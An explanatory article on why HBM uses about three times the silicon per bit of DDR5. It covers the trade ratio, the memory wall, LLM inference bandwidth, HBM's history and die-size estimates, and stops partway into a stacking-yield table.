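# Micron's 2026 warning about the silicon cost of high-bandwidth memory

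## DRAM, HBM and how silicon cost is counted

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast, stacked memory placed beside the processor in machines that train and run AI models. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at the American memory maker Micron, told the Hot Chips conference on 23 August 2026 that HBM needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 to hold the same amount of data. DDR5 is the standard memory in current PCs and servers. Sreeramaneni added that the gap grows with every generation. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) linked that trend to the year's record prices for PC memory.

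Hot Chips began in 1989 and takes place every August in Silicon Valley. More than 500 chip designers, analysts and reporters attend to hear about new processors and related chips, with an emphasis on real products. Speakers show slides and need not submit a paper, so they usually give numbers without explaining how they calculated them. The published programme (Hot Chips, 2026) lists Sreeramaneni's talk in a morning tutorial on memory, alongside talks by engineers from Samsung and SK hynix.

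Micron and two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make practically all the world's HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) estimates that SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. The three also dominate the wider market for DRAM, which includes both HBM and DDR5. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), give Samsung 38% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese maker CXMT 9%. Only a few companies therefore know how many wafers HBM really uses, and all of them earn more when memory is scarce, which is a reason for caution about the figures they supply.

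### From cells to wafers

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor, which holds a tiny electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch between the capacitor and a wire. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. To read the cell, the chip turns on the transistor and lets the charge flow onto the wire, where an amplifier detects the small change in voltage. Reading empties the capacitor, so the amplifier then has to write the value back. The memory is called dynamic because charge also leaks away between reads, so the chip must refresh every cell many times a second.

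A die is a single chip, a rectangle of silicon often about the size of a fingernail, with billions of these cells laid out in grids. It also holds amplifiers, wiring, power lines and the circuits that send data out. These parts store no data, but the space they take up is a large part of why HBM dies are larger.

Factories do not make dies one at a time. They start with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and put it through hundreds of steps that build the same die over and over across its surface. Then they test the dies and saw them apart. Some don't work, and the share that does is the yield. What comes out of the factory is therefore

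bits = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × bits per die

The first term is the hardest to change because floor space and machinery fix how many wafers a plant can process each month, and a new plant takes years to build. Customers order memory in gigabytes, and the other three terms determine how many gigabytes a wafer produces.

The usual way to get more bits from each wafer is to move to a new technology node, a generation of the manufacturing process with smaller cells. Micron calls its recent nodes 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma; Samsung and SK hynix call theirs 1a, 1b and 1c. Because nodes differ in bits per wafer, a company's bit output doesn't always rise and fall with its wafer capacity. In March 2024, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) forecast that the company would end its fiscal year with over a tenth less DRAM wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, because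 converting old production lines to newer nodes had reduced capacity. Micron still planned to keep its share of the bits sold. HBM, by contrast, yields fewer bits from the same wafer.

### A DDR5 module and an HBM stack

A DDR5 module is a narrow circuit board with a row of DRAM chips, each in its own package. It plugs into a socket on the computer's main board, and 64 data lines connect it to the processor over several centimetres of copper track. The owner can replace the module if it fails or if they want more memory.

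HBM uses the same kind of cell as ordinary DRAM, but the maker grinds the DRAM dies thin and stacks them, typically 8, 12 or 16 high. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) pass through each die and connect the layers. A base die at the bottom of the stack passes data between the layers above and the processor. Micron's 12-layer stack of HBM3E, the generation that went into volume production in 2024, holds 36 gigabytes (GB), or 3 GB per DRAM die.

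The finished stack sits next to the processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), inside a single package. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer, commonly made of silicon, with wiring far finer than a circuit board can carry. The wiring must be fine because each stack has so many data connections, about 1,000 for HBM3E and about 2,000 for its successor, HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Short distances also help, because a signal that travels a few millimetres can run fast at a lower voltage. In Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem*, the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh compares memory and processors to buildings joined by highways, where HBM stacks the buildings 12 or 16 storeys high and adds lanes to the road.

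A bad part in this arrangement can't be unplugged. *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) quotes Sreeramaneni as pointing out that one unreliable DRAM die is a problem for the entire package, including the GPU. Stacking also makes a high yield harder to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of being added without a fault and that one fault ruins the stack. The chance of a good stack is then 0.99¹², or about 0.89, so roughly one stack in nine is discarded along with its good dies.

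### Bandwidth and capacity

A memory's capacity is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth is how much data it can deliver per second. Bandwidth equals the number of data lines times the speed of each line. Micron (2026) announced an HBM4 stack with 36 GB of capacity and a little over 11 gigabits per second on each line. The table compares it with a large DDR5 server module running at a common DDR5 speed.

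| | DDR5 module | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 128 GB | 36 GB |
| Data lines | 64 | 2,048 |
| Speed per line | 6.4 gigabits per second | 11 gigabits per second |
| Bandwidth | 51 GB per second | 2,816 GB per second |
| Time to read everything once | 2.5 seconds | 0.013 seconds |

The DDR5 module holds three and a half times as much as the HBM4 stack, but reading it from end to end takes almost 200 times as long. This is mostly because HBM4 has more lines; each one is less than twice as fast as a DDR5 line. Faster modules don't change the comparison much. Naji's *Total Recall*, an analysis from the investment bank William Blair, puts the range for modules at about 50 to 100 GB per second.

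An AI model generating text has to read its stored parameters repeatedly. If memory can't supply them quickly enough, an expensive GPU sits idle, an example of what engineers call the memory wall. HBM addresses this bandwidth problem but not the shortage of capacity. Keren Bergman, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, told Scientific American that the memory close to the processor holds ten to a hundred times less than growing AI models need. Buyers of AI hardware want more bandwidth and more gigabytes, and every extra gigabyte of HBM takes up wafer area.

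### The trade ratio

Micron's name for the exchange rate between the two products is the trade ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{wafers per HBM bit}}{\text{wafers per DDR5 bit}}$$

If a wafer yields 300 units of DDR5 capacity and R is 3, the same wafer yields 100 units of HBM capacity.

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and makes 30,000 units. If it switches 20 wafers to HBM, it makes 24,000 units of DDR5 and 2,000 of HBM. That is 26,000 units, 13% fewer, with every machine still running. If R rises to 4 in the next generation and HBM customers still want 2,000 units, the factory needs nearly 27 wafers for them, and DDR5 output falls to 22,000. Sreeramaneni's claim that the ratio is growing therefore matters as much as the figure of three.

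R compares HBM with DDR5 by wafers used per working bit, so it includes yield as well as die size. An HBM die therefore need not be three times the size of a DDR5 die with the same capacity for R to be three. For example, if HBM needed twice the area per bit and its yield were two-thirds of DDR5's, R would be 2 ÷ ⅔ = 3. (Those two numbers are invented; Micron gives only the overall ratio.) The slide that ServeTheHome described likewise attributes the threefold figure, which applies to HBM3E, to a combination of design, packaging and manufacturing complexity.

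The ratio also assumes that both kinds of memory are made on the same node. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E "consumes approximately three times the wafer supply as D5 [DDR5]" for a given number of bits "in the same technology node". If a new node got 30% more bits from a wafer, comparing HBM on the old node with DDR5 on the new one would raise the ratio from 3 to 3.9, even though HBM had not changed. The reverse comparison would lower it to 2.3. Makers do use different nodes. Samsung builds the DRAM dies of its HBM4 on its 1c node, according to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis (2026), while Micron used 1-beta for HBM3E. The type of memory used for comparison also varies. In a June 2026 statement summarized by S&P Global (2026), Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, said HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of "conventional DRAM", which is a broader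 category than DDR5.

An outsider can estimate something like R from market totals. In *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), the research firm TrendForce forecasts that HBM will take about 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 and supply about 9% of DRAM bits. The other 78% of wafers would then supply 91% of bits. On those figures, other DRAM yields about 2.9 times as many bits per wafer as HBM, or between 2.6 and 3.1 times allowing for rounding in the percentages. That is close to Micron's number, but it is little more than a consistency check, because it compares HBM with all other DRAM, including old nodes, and an analyst who had simply assumed a ratio of about three would arrive at much the same percentages.

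It is also unclear from Micron's 2024 definition whether the wafers used for base dies belong in the count. SemiAnalysis reported that SK hynix has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4, while Micron makes its own. A base die from TSMC uses silicon but no DRAM wafer. Including base dies probably makes little difference. A 12-layer stack has one base die for 12 DRAM dies, so if they are all about the same size, counting the base die adds around 8% and raises a ratio of 3 to 3.25.

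R's larger omissions are bandwidth and energy. It counts a bit of HBM and a bit of DDR5 as the same product, but they aren't the same for a GPU. With R at 3, the silicon in one 36 GB stack could have made 108 GB of DDR5, or nearly seven 16 GB modules. Seven such modules, each with its own 64 lines at the speed in the table, would together deliver about 360 GB per second, roughly an eighth of what the HBM4 stack delivers. HBM therefore provides more bandwidth per wafer than DDR5. R also leaves out the energy used to move each bit, which HBM's short connections reduce.

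R also excludes price, on which published figures conflict. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. Two months earlier, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) had put HBM near price parity with conventional DRAM, despite costing roughly three times as much to make. An HBM wafer and a DDR5 wafer bring in the same revenue when HBM sells for R times as much per bit. If R is three, a fivefold price would mean that HBM wafers earn far more than DDR5 wafers. Yet TrendForce calculated that from the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of DDR5 for 64 GB server modules, which puts the price multiple below about three. The fivefold figure appears to date from before DDR5 prices rose sharply. By mid-2026, a maker that moved a wafer from DDR5 server memory to HBM was therefore losing revenue as well as producing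 fewer bits.

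## 1995 to 2022: the memory wall and the first stacked memory

Engineers noticed decades ago that processor speeds were rising much faster than DRAM speeds. In 1989 the computer scientist John Ousterhout warned that memory bandwidth was likely to limit future machines (quoted in a talk by McKee, 2003). The term "memory wall" caught on when Wulf and McKee (1995) tried to estimate, in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, how soon memory would become the limit.

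Their argument concerns the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of recently used data. If the data is in the cache, the processor gets it almost at once. If not, the processor has to wait for DRAM. The average time to get a piece of data is therefore

$$t_{avg} = p\,t_c + (1-p)\,t_m$$

where p is the share of requests that the cache can meet, t_c is the time to read the cache and t_m is the time to read DRAM. Wulf and McKee set t_c at one processor cycle. They assumed a perfect cache, which fails only when a program uses a piece of data for the first time, and put such failures at 1% of requests. DRAM started out four times slower than the cache. They then let processors improve by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%, so that DRAM became 1.68 times slower each year from the processor's point of view.

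The average access time barely changes for the first few years, because 99% of requests never reach DRAM. Then the remaining 1% begin to dominate, and the projected average rises from about 1.5 cycles in 2000 to 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Since at least one instruction in five uses memory, Wulf and McKee placed the wall at an average of five cycles. Past that point, memory speed alone determines how long a program takes, and a faster processor makes no difference.

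They added that the prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of an end to faster computers, and it was wrong as a forecast for all programs. Processors did not keep improving by 80% a year, and by 2008 makers were adding cores instead. The argument itself also had a flaw, the fixed 1%, which Ertl objected to in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*. A program can use a given piece of data for the first time only once, so the number of such failures depends on how much data it uses and hardly at all on how long it runs. Ertl calculated the total time they take as the memory used divided by the memory bandwidth, which came to a few seconds at most on the fast machines of the time. A program that keeps reusing the same data spends that time once and then runs from the cache. But Ertl accepted that the gap was widening and that some programs would hit the wall.

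Language models do hit the memory wall, and Ertl's own calculation shows why. A GPU's cache holds tens of megabytes and a large model takes up tens of gigabytes, so most parameters have left the cache by the time the GPU needs them again. Each word or part of a word the GPU produces therefore takes the full time to read them from memory, which is the memory used divided by the bandwidth.

The memory wall for AI differs somewhat from the one in the 1995 note. Wulf and McKee calculated the delay of each access, but AI is usually limited by how much data arrives per second. HBM increases this bandwidth but does little to reduce delay. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives the same rough range of 10 to 100 nanoseconds per read for HBM4 and DDR5.

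### The roofline model

A simple formula shows whether memory or arithmetic limits a given program. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, published it in 2008:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the program does for each byte it fetches from memory. On a graph, the formula is a line that slopes upward and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof. More bandwidth speeds up a program on the slope, and a faster processor speeds up a program on the flat part.

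One of their examples was a machine with AMD Opteron chips that could do 17.6 billion operations a second and fetch 15 GB a second from memory. Memory limits a program that does one operation per byte to 15 billion operations a second on this machine. At two operations per byte, memory would allow 30 billion, so the limit is the processor's 17.6 billion. AMD's next Opteron had four times the arithmetic speed but used the same socket and the same memory. A program therefore needed 4.4 operations per byte to use the processor's full speed, up from about 1. The program with one operation per byte ran no faster on the new chip. In principle, most of the four scientific calculations that Williams and colleagues tried would run no faster either. The four ranged from 0.17 to 1.64 operations per byte.

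The corner has since moved much further, because arithmetic speed tripled every two years while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6 times, by the estimate of Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*. For Nvidia's A100, a GPU introduced in 2020, it is at 156 operations per byte. (The A100 figure counts less precise arithmetic than the Opteron one, which exaggerates the change.)

### Why writing text takes so much bandwidth

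A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 with 80 GB of HBM3, can read about 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, so for a single user it can produce at most

3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

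A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would still produce 48 tokens a second. Each one-byte parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does two operations per byte, which is far down the memory-limited slope of the roofline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same calculation for an A100 with two bytes per parameter. The GPU reads 140 GB per token at 2 TB a second, which limits it to 14.3 tokens a second and leaves its arithmetic units idle 99.4% of the time.

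When the GPU reads the user's prompt, it has all the tokens at the start and can process them together. One pass through the parameters then serves thousands of tokens, so arithmetic rather than bandwidth is usually the limit. Ma and Patterson note that training resembles this phase. Bandwidth is therefore mainly a problem when running models for users. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the bandwidth they need but not the capacity, because all the parameters still have to be in memory.

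The main remedy is to serve many users at once. The GPU reads a parameter and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch before reading the next one. With 64 users, it does 64 times as much arithmetic per byte of parameters. If parameters were all it had to read, the H100 in the example could produce 64 times as many tokens, about 3,060 a second in total, though no single user would get more than 48.

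But each user also has a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, which the GPU reads again for every new token. (Despite the name, it sits mostly in HBM and not in the processor's own cache.) It is useless to anyone else in the batch. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate its size as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes

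The first 2 accounts for the "key" and "value" that the model stores for each token. Heads are the parallel units a model uses to look back over earlier text. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the cache takes up 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. The table adds this amount to the example.

| Users at once | Memory read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
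|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 47 | 47 |
| 7 | 79 GB | 42 | about 300 |
| 64 | 153 GB | 22 | about 1,400 |

Serving 64 users at once produces 30 times as many tokens as serving one, but less than half as many as if the GPU only had to read the parameters. An H100 can't serve that many, because doing so takes 153 GB of memory and it has 80 GB. Once the parameters are loaded, there is room for seven conversations. Capacity limits the batch size, which determines how well the GPU uses its bandwidth. This is one reason AI companies want more gigabytes of HBM as well as faster HBM.

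*PAPI (2025)* supports this picture with an analysis of a 30-billion-parameter model on an A100. With batches of up to 16 users, memory limited every part of the work. Beyond 32 users, arithmetic became the limit for the layers that all users share. The step that reads each user's own cache remained limited by memory at every batch size, because adding users doesn't let the GPU reuse the data it reads there. The analysis assumed that the GPU handled eight tokens per user in each pass, so each reading of the parameters served 128 tokens with 16 users and 256 with 32. The threshold matches the A100's roofline, whose corner lies between those two token counts.

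The memory a conversation needs depends on its length and on the model's design. By Patel and Singh's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, would need 19.3 GB for the same 4,000 tokens, about 15 times as much as Llama 3. Most of the difference arises because groups of heads in Llama share keys and values. But longer conversations can quickly cancel that saving. At 128,000 tokens, enough for a long book, Llama's cache grows to 42.9 GB for one person.

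### Many slow wires instead of a few fast ones

The engineers who designed HBM had computer games in mind. Graphics cards of the early 2010s used GDDR5, a kind of DRAM that sits in separate chips around the GPU and sends data over a few hundred very fast wires. Sending data faster over a wire takes more power. AMD estimated that memory used 15 to 20% of the Radeon R9 290X card's 250 watts, according to *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory* (Smith, 2015). Much of that power went to distributing the fast clock signal that synchronizes the chips. A GPU has a fixed power budget, so power used for memory leaves less for arithmetic.

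A designer can also get more bandwidth by adding wires and running each one more slowly. The R9 290X had 512 data wires at 5 gigabits per second each, for a total of 320 GB per second. Four stacks of first-generation HBM have 4,096 wires at 1 gigabit per second each, for a total of 512 GB per second. Slower signals over shorter distances need much less energy. Mike O'Connor, a researcher at Nvidia, put HBM at about 6 to 7 picojoules per bit and GDDR5 at 18 to 22. According to his *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* (2014), each of the four DRAM dies in a stack has two channels of 128 wires, and every channel works as an independent memory with its own commands and timing.

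Using that many wires is practical only with an interposer and TSVs, and both took years to develop. SK hynix says it began working on HBM in 2009. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the first HBM standard in October 2013, and SK hynix released the first stacks that December.

The first graphics card to use them was AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, released in mid-2015. Joe Macri, a chief technology officer at AMD, presented the design at Hot Chips that August. In *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture*, Macri (2015) reported 60% more bandwidth than GDDR5 for 60% less power, on AMD's own measurements, and about a third of the circuit board area. He gave no figure for the memory's wafer area.

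HBM took up much less space on a graphics card than GDDR5, but that did not mean it used less silicon. Smith calculated that 1 GB of GDDR5 occupied 672 square millimetres of the board, or 336 with the largest chips then in use, against 35 for an HBM stack. He pointed out that a stack contains several dies, so there was "still quite a bit of silicon in play". If each of the four DRAM dies was about as large as the stack's footprint, they came to about 140 square millimetres in total, plus the base die. The interposer added another 1,011 square millimetres in the Fury X, compared with 596 for the GPU, though it contained only wiring and AMD's suppliers could make it on old, cheap equipment.

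The Fury X also had just 4 GB of memory, while Nvidia's competing Titan X had 12 GB of GDDR5. Its buyers got more bandwidth but less capacity, as HBM buyers do today. Daum's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* describes the card as a commercial disappointment, held back by the high cost of HBM. At the time, Kevin Widmer, a marketing executive at SK hynix's American arm, said in a statement carried by Evertiq that HBM was "effectively breaking down the memory wall barrier". ServeTheHome reported that Micron's 2026 talk still had a slide on the memory wall, with the gap widening.

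### From HBM2 to HBM3

JEDEC revised the standard several times over the next few years. The table gives the maximums that Ma and Patterson list for each generation, and many products were smaller or slower. The Fury X's stacks, for instance, held 1 GB each.

| | HBM | HBM2 | HBM2E | HBM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
| Interface width (data wires) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
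| Speed per wire (gigabits per second) | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DRAM dies per stack | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Capacity per stack | 4 GB | 8 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | 128 | 307 | 461 | 819 |
| Example GPU | AMD Fury X | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Stacks on that GPU | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The generations are less distinct than the columns suggest. For example, JEDEC's December 2018 update to HBM2 already allowed stacks of 24 GB at 307 GB per second, according to Semiconductor Digest's *JEDEC updates groundbreaking high bandwidth memory standard*.

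Capacity grew sixfold in nine years, through taller stacks and denser dies. Bandwidth grew by a factor of 6.4, entirely from faster wires, because the number of wires stayed the same until HBM4 doubled it. By 2022, HBM3's wires ran at 6.4 gigabits per second, close to the 7 of the fastest GDDR5 cards in 2015, and there were far more of them. The short distance still kept the energy per bit down, but the DRAM dies now had to deliver data at a rate that the designers of "wide and slow" memory had set out to avoid. Faster delivery needs more circuitry on the die, and outsiders first got figures for the extra area with HBM3E, the generation after HBM3.

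### A small corner of the DRAM business

For most of this period HBM sold poorly. Myeong-jae Park, who heads HBM design at SK hynix, recalled in 2024 that customers in the 2010s saw little use for such speed and that people at the company openly called the HBM design department "somewhere off the beaten path". HBM2 ran into development problems, and the market grew more slowly than the company had hoped. SK hynix says demand picked up only in 2020, with HBM2E and the growth of AI. The company began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022, seven months after developing it, according to SK hynix's *First Movers on a Path That No-one Has Taken Before* (2022).

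Even in 2022, HBM brought in only 2.6% of DRAM revenue, by TrendForce estimates in The Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "HBM Share in DRAM Sales to Rise to 20% This Year"* (2024). This gives a rough upper limit on HBM's share of DRAM wafers. If HBM sold for at least three times as much per bit as other DRAM, and the trade ratio was no more than three, then an HBM wafer earned at least as much as any other DRAM wafer, so HBM took at most 2.6% of them. The price assumption is probably safe, since TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) put HBM at about five times the price of DDR5.

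Converting all those wafers back to ordinary DRAM would have raised world memory output by less than 2%. Converting the 22% of wafers that HBM is due to take by the end of 2026 would raise it by about 17%. HBM could therefore have used three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM throughout its first decade without PC memory buyers noticing.

The few customers had little reason to care how much silicon HBM used either. It went into expensive products first, where memory was one cost among many, and buyers paid for finished GPUs, not wafers. Ordinary memory was also about to become cheap. DRAM revenue fell from $80 billion in 2022 to $51.8 billion in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily. HBM revenue rose from about $2 billion to more than $4 billion over the same year, while revenue from all other DRAM dropped by almost 40%. Makers with unsold memory had spare wafers. In a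 release that TechPowerUp reposted, TrendForce described HBM supply as sufficient in 2022. In 2023 AI orders surged, and customers began booking HBM in advance.

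## 2023 and 2024: the first figures for HBM3E's silicon cost

At the end of 2023 Micron was still losing money, with an operating loss of $955 million for the quarter. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that memory would become scarcer and prices would rise through 2024, partly because of HBM. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), dated 20 December, an HBM3E die was "roughly twice the size of equivalent-capacity D5" across the industry. Each stack also needed a logic die at the bottom, and its complicated packaging lowered yields. Mehrotra concluded that HBM took "more than two times the wafer supply" of DDR5 for the same number of bits.

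Three months later, on 20 March 2024, Micron put HBM3E's trade ratio at about three "in the same technology node" and expected HBM4's to be higher because of its performance and packaging. When an analyst asked on that day's call about wafers moving to HBM, Mehrotra answered that HBM3E needed "nearly three times more wafers than DDR5" and that the ratio was "really common across the industry", according to the transcript on Insider Monkey. Micron repeated the claim almost word for word in its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024).

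Micron didn't explain why the figure for the same product had gone from "more than two" to three. It also didn't give yields or say which DDR5 die it meant. Some of this can be worked out from the chip's design.

### 256 gigabytes per second from one die

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires. Its dies work in groups of four called ranks, as ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes, so each die in a rank uses 256 of the wires. If every wire carries 8 gigabits per second, one die delivers

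256 wires × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 256 GB per second

DDR5 dies come with 4, 8 or 16 data wires. One with 8 wires at the same speed delivers

8 wires × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 8 GB per second

Tom's Hardware gave these two figures for a single die in its report on Micron's 2026 talk. The 32-fold difference comes entirely from the number of wires.

The real gap is often wider, because eight gigabits per second is fast for DDR5 and slow for HBM3E. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) lists HBM3E at 8.0 to 9.8 gigabits per second and a four-wire DDR5 die at 4.8 to 6.4.

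| Die | Data wires | Speed per wire (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, slowest | 256 | 8.0 | 256 |
| HBM3E, fastest | 256 | 9.8 | 314 |
| DDR5, 8 wires | 8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| DDR5, 8 wires | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| DDR5, 4 wires | 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The first HBM dies, in 2013, delivered 32 GB per second. An HBM3E die has to deliver at least eight times that over the same number of wires.

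Adding layers to a stack doesn't reduce the speed at which each die must be able to send data. A 12-layer stack has three ranks of four dies that share the same 1,024 wires, and only one rank sends data at a time. All twelve dies still need the circuits to send it at full speed, so a customer who wants a taller stack for its capacity also pays for bandwidth circuits that are idle two-thirds of the time.

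### Where the extra area goes

HBM differs from DDR5 almost entirely in the circuits around the memory cells, as Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) explain in *The Memory Wall*, a SemiAnalysis article.

The most visible difference is the number of banks, the sections of a die that work independently. A bank can have only one row of cells open at a time, so to read from another row it has to close the first and open the second. Patel and colleagues estimate that a bank could deliver 256 gigabits per second at its peak but averages about half that, or 16 GB per second, because it spends at least half its time changing rows. On that estimate, a DDR5 die sending 8 GB per second needs less than one bank's output, while an HBM3E die sending 256 GB per second needs 16 banks delivering data all the time. It needs many more than that in total, because requests don't spread evenly over the banks and some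 banks are always busy refreshing their cells.

Micron's HBM3E has 128 banks per die, according to ServeTheHome, and DDR5 has 32. The 256 wires of an HBM3E die form four channels that take separate commands, so each channel has 32 banks, as many as an entire DDR5 die. On a 24-gigabit die, a bank holds 192 megabits in HBM3E and 768 in DDR5. But each bank needs its own circuits to select rows and columns and to send data out, and these don't shrink in proportion to the bank.

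The data then has to cross the die. A bank outputs 256 bits at a time, so the peak rate that Patel and colleagues give equals about 1 gigabit per second on each internal line. At that speed, a die needs around 2,000 internal lines to deliver 256 GB per second, compared with 64 lines for 8 GB per second. The lines and the amplifiers that drive them take up room.

All this activity needs current, and refreshing cells draws especially large amounts. The current enters a stack from the bottom and loses voltage on the way up. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, report that SK hynix's earlier dies had two strips of TSVs for power and that its HBM3E has them all around the die. This increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold and cut the voltage loss by up to 75% on one of the supply lines. SK hynix engineers Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) described the design in a chip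 conference paper, *A 48GB 16-High 1280GB/s HBM3E DRAM with All-Around Power TSV*. The full title also mentions "TSV Area Optimization", so the designers were evidently concerned about the space these wires occupy.

TSVs take up space because the maker can't put cells where they run. By SemiAnalysis's 2024 count, more than 1,200 signal wires in a stack run through TSVs, plus the power wires. Both SemiAnalysis articles treat TSVs as the reason HBM dies are larger than DDR dies. That explanation seems too simple, given the banks and data paths, and it can be checked against measurements of real dies.

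### How large the die is

Two days before Micron's March statement, TrendForce published a much lower estimate of die size than Micron's. *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (Wu, 2024) reported that an HBM die was generally 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same node and capacity, using as its example a 24-gigabit die, the size used in HBM3E. Micron had said the HBM3E die was about 100% larger.

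TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, has published the sizes of several DDR5 dies. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) gives 37.98 square millimetres for a 16-gigabit DDR5 die that SK hynix makes on its 1b node. SK hynix also uses that node for HBM3E, according to Hsu, so this is the right die to compare it with. With the same number of bits per square millimetre, a 24-gigabit DDR5 die would be 57 square millimetres. If Micron's factor of two held for SK hynix, its HBM3E die would be about 114 square millimetres. Wu's estimate would make it 77 to 83.

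An HBM3E die has to fit inside its package. SK hynix's HBM packages grew from 10 by 11 millimetres in an earlier generation to 12.4 by 11 in HBM4, so an HBM3E die is presumably no larger than the HBM4 package, which is about 136 square millimetres, or 2.4 times the area of the DDR5 die.

HBM3, the previous generation, helps set a lower limit. The 2025 SemiAnalysis article lists a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's HBM3 and 0.296, or 85% more, for a DDR4 die from the same company and node. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* confirms that the HBM3 die is on the 1z node. But Micron compares HBM with DDR5, and early DDR5 dies were less dense than DDR4. TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* gives an area of 66.26 square millimetres for Micron's own 16-gigabit DDR5 die on 1z.

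| Die | Node | Gigabits per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix HBM3 | 1z | 0.16 |
| SK hynix DDR4 | 1z | 0.30 |
| Micron DDR5 | 1z | 0.24 |
| CXMT DDR5 | similar to 1z | 0.24 |
| SK hynix DDR5 | 1b | 0.42 |

The HBM3 die is about 1.5 times as large per bit as DDR5, not 1.85 times. This figure is approximate because the two companies' 1z nodes aren't identical, but CXMT's die gives the same ratio. HBM3E's ratio is probably no lower, because each of its dies has to deliver at least a quarter more data per second than an HBM3 die.

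That leaves a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.4 for HBM3E. Micron's "roughly twice" is near the middle, and Wu's 1.35 to 1.45 is a little below the bottom. The measurements support Micron's figure only indirectly, since they are mostly of SK hynix's chips. TechInsights hadn't analysed any Micron HBM when Mehrotra gave the figure. Its first such study, *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, dealt with the packaging and interconnect of a 12-layer HBM3E stack from a later Nvidia system.

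The same numbers suggest that TSVs alone do not double the die. SemiAnalysis puts the distance between neighbouring TSVs at about 40 micrometres. If each TSV takes up a square of that width, 1,200 signal TSVs occupy about 2 square millimetres. If HBM3E had as many TSVs in total as SK hynix lists for HBM4, roughly 20,000 for twice as many data wires, they would occupy 32 square millimetres. A die twice the size of a DDR5 die has an extra 57 square millimetres, so banks, data paths and other circuits would have to account for at least 25 of those.

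A die at most 2.4 times as large doesn't fully account for a trade ratio of three. The rest has to come from the base die and from silicon that the maker throws away.

### The base die and the losses in stacking

Up to HBM3E, the base die used an ordinary kind of transistor that memory makers could produce themselves, so they made the die from their own wafer supply. If the base die is as large as a DRAM die, it adds 8% to the silicon in a 12-layer stack and 12.5% in the 8-layer stacks that Micron sold first.

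Stacking then wastes some good dies, because one fault can ruin the whole stack. For n layers that each succeed with probability p, the share of good stacks is

$$Y = p^n$$

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
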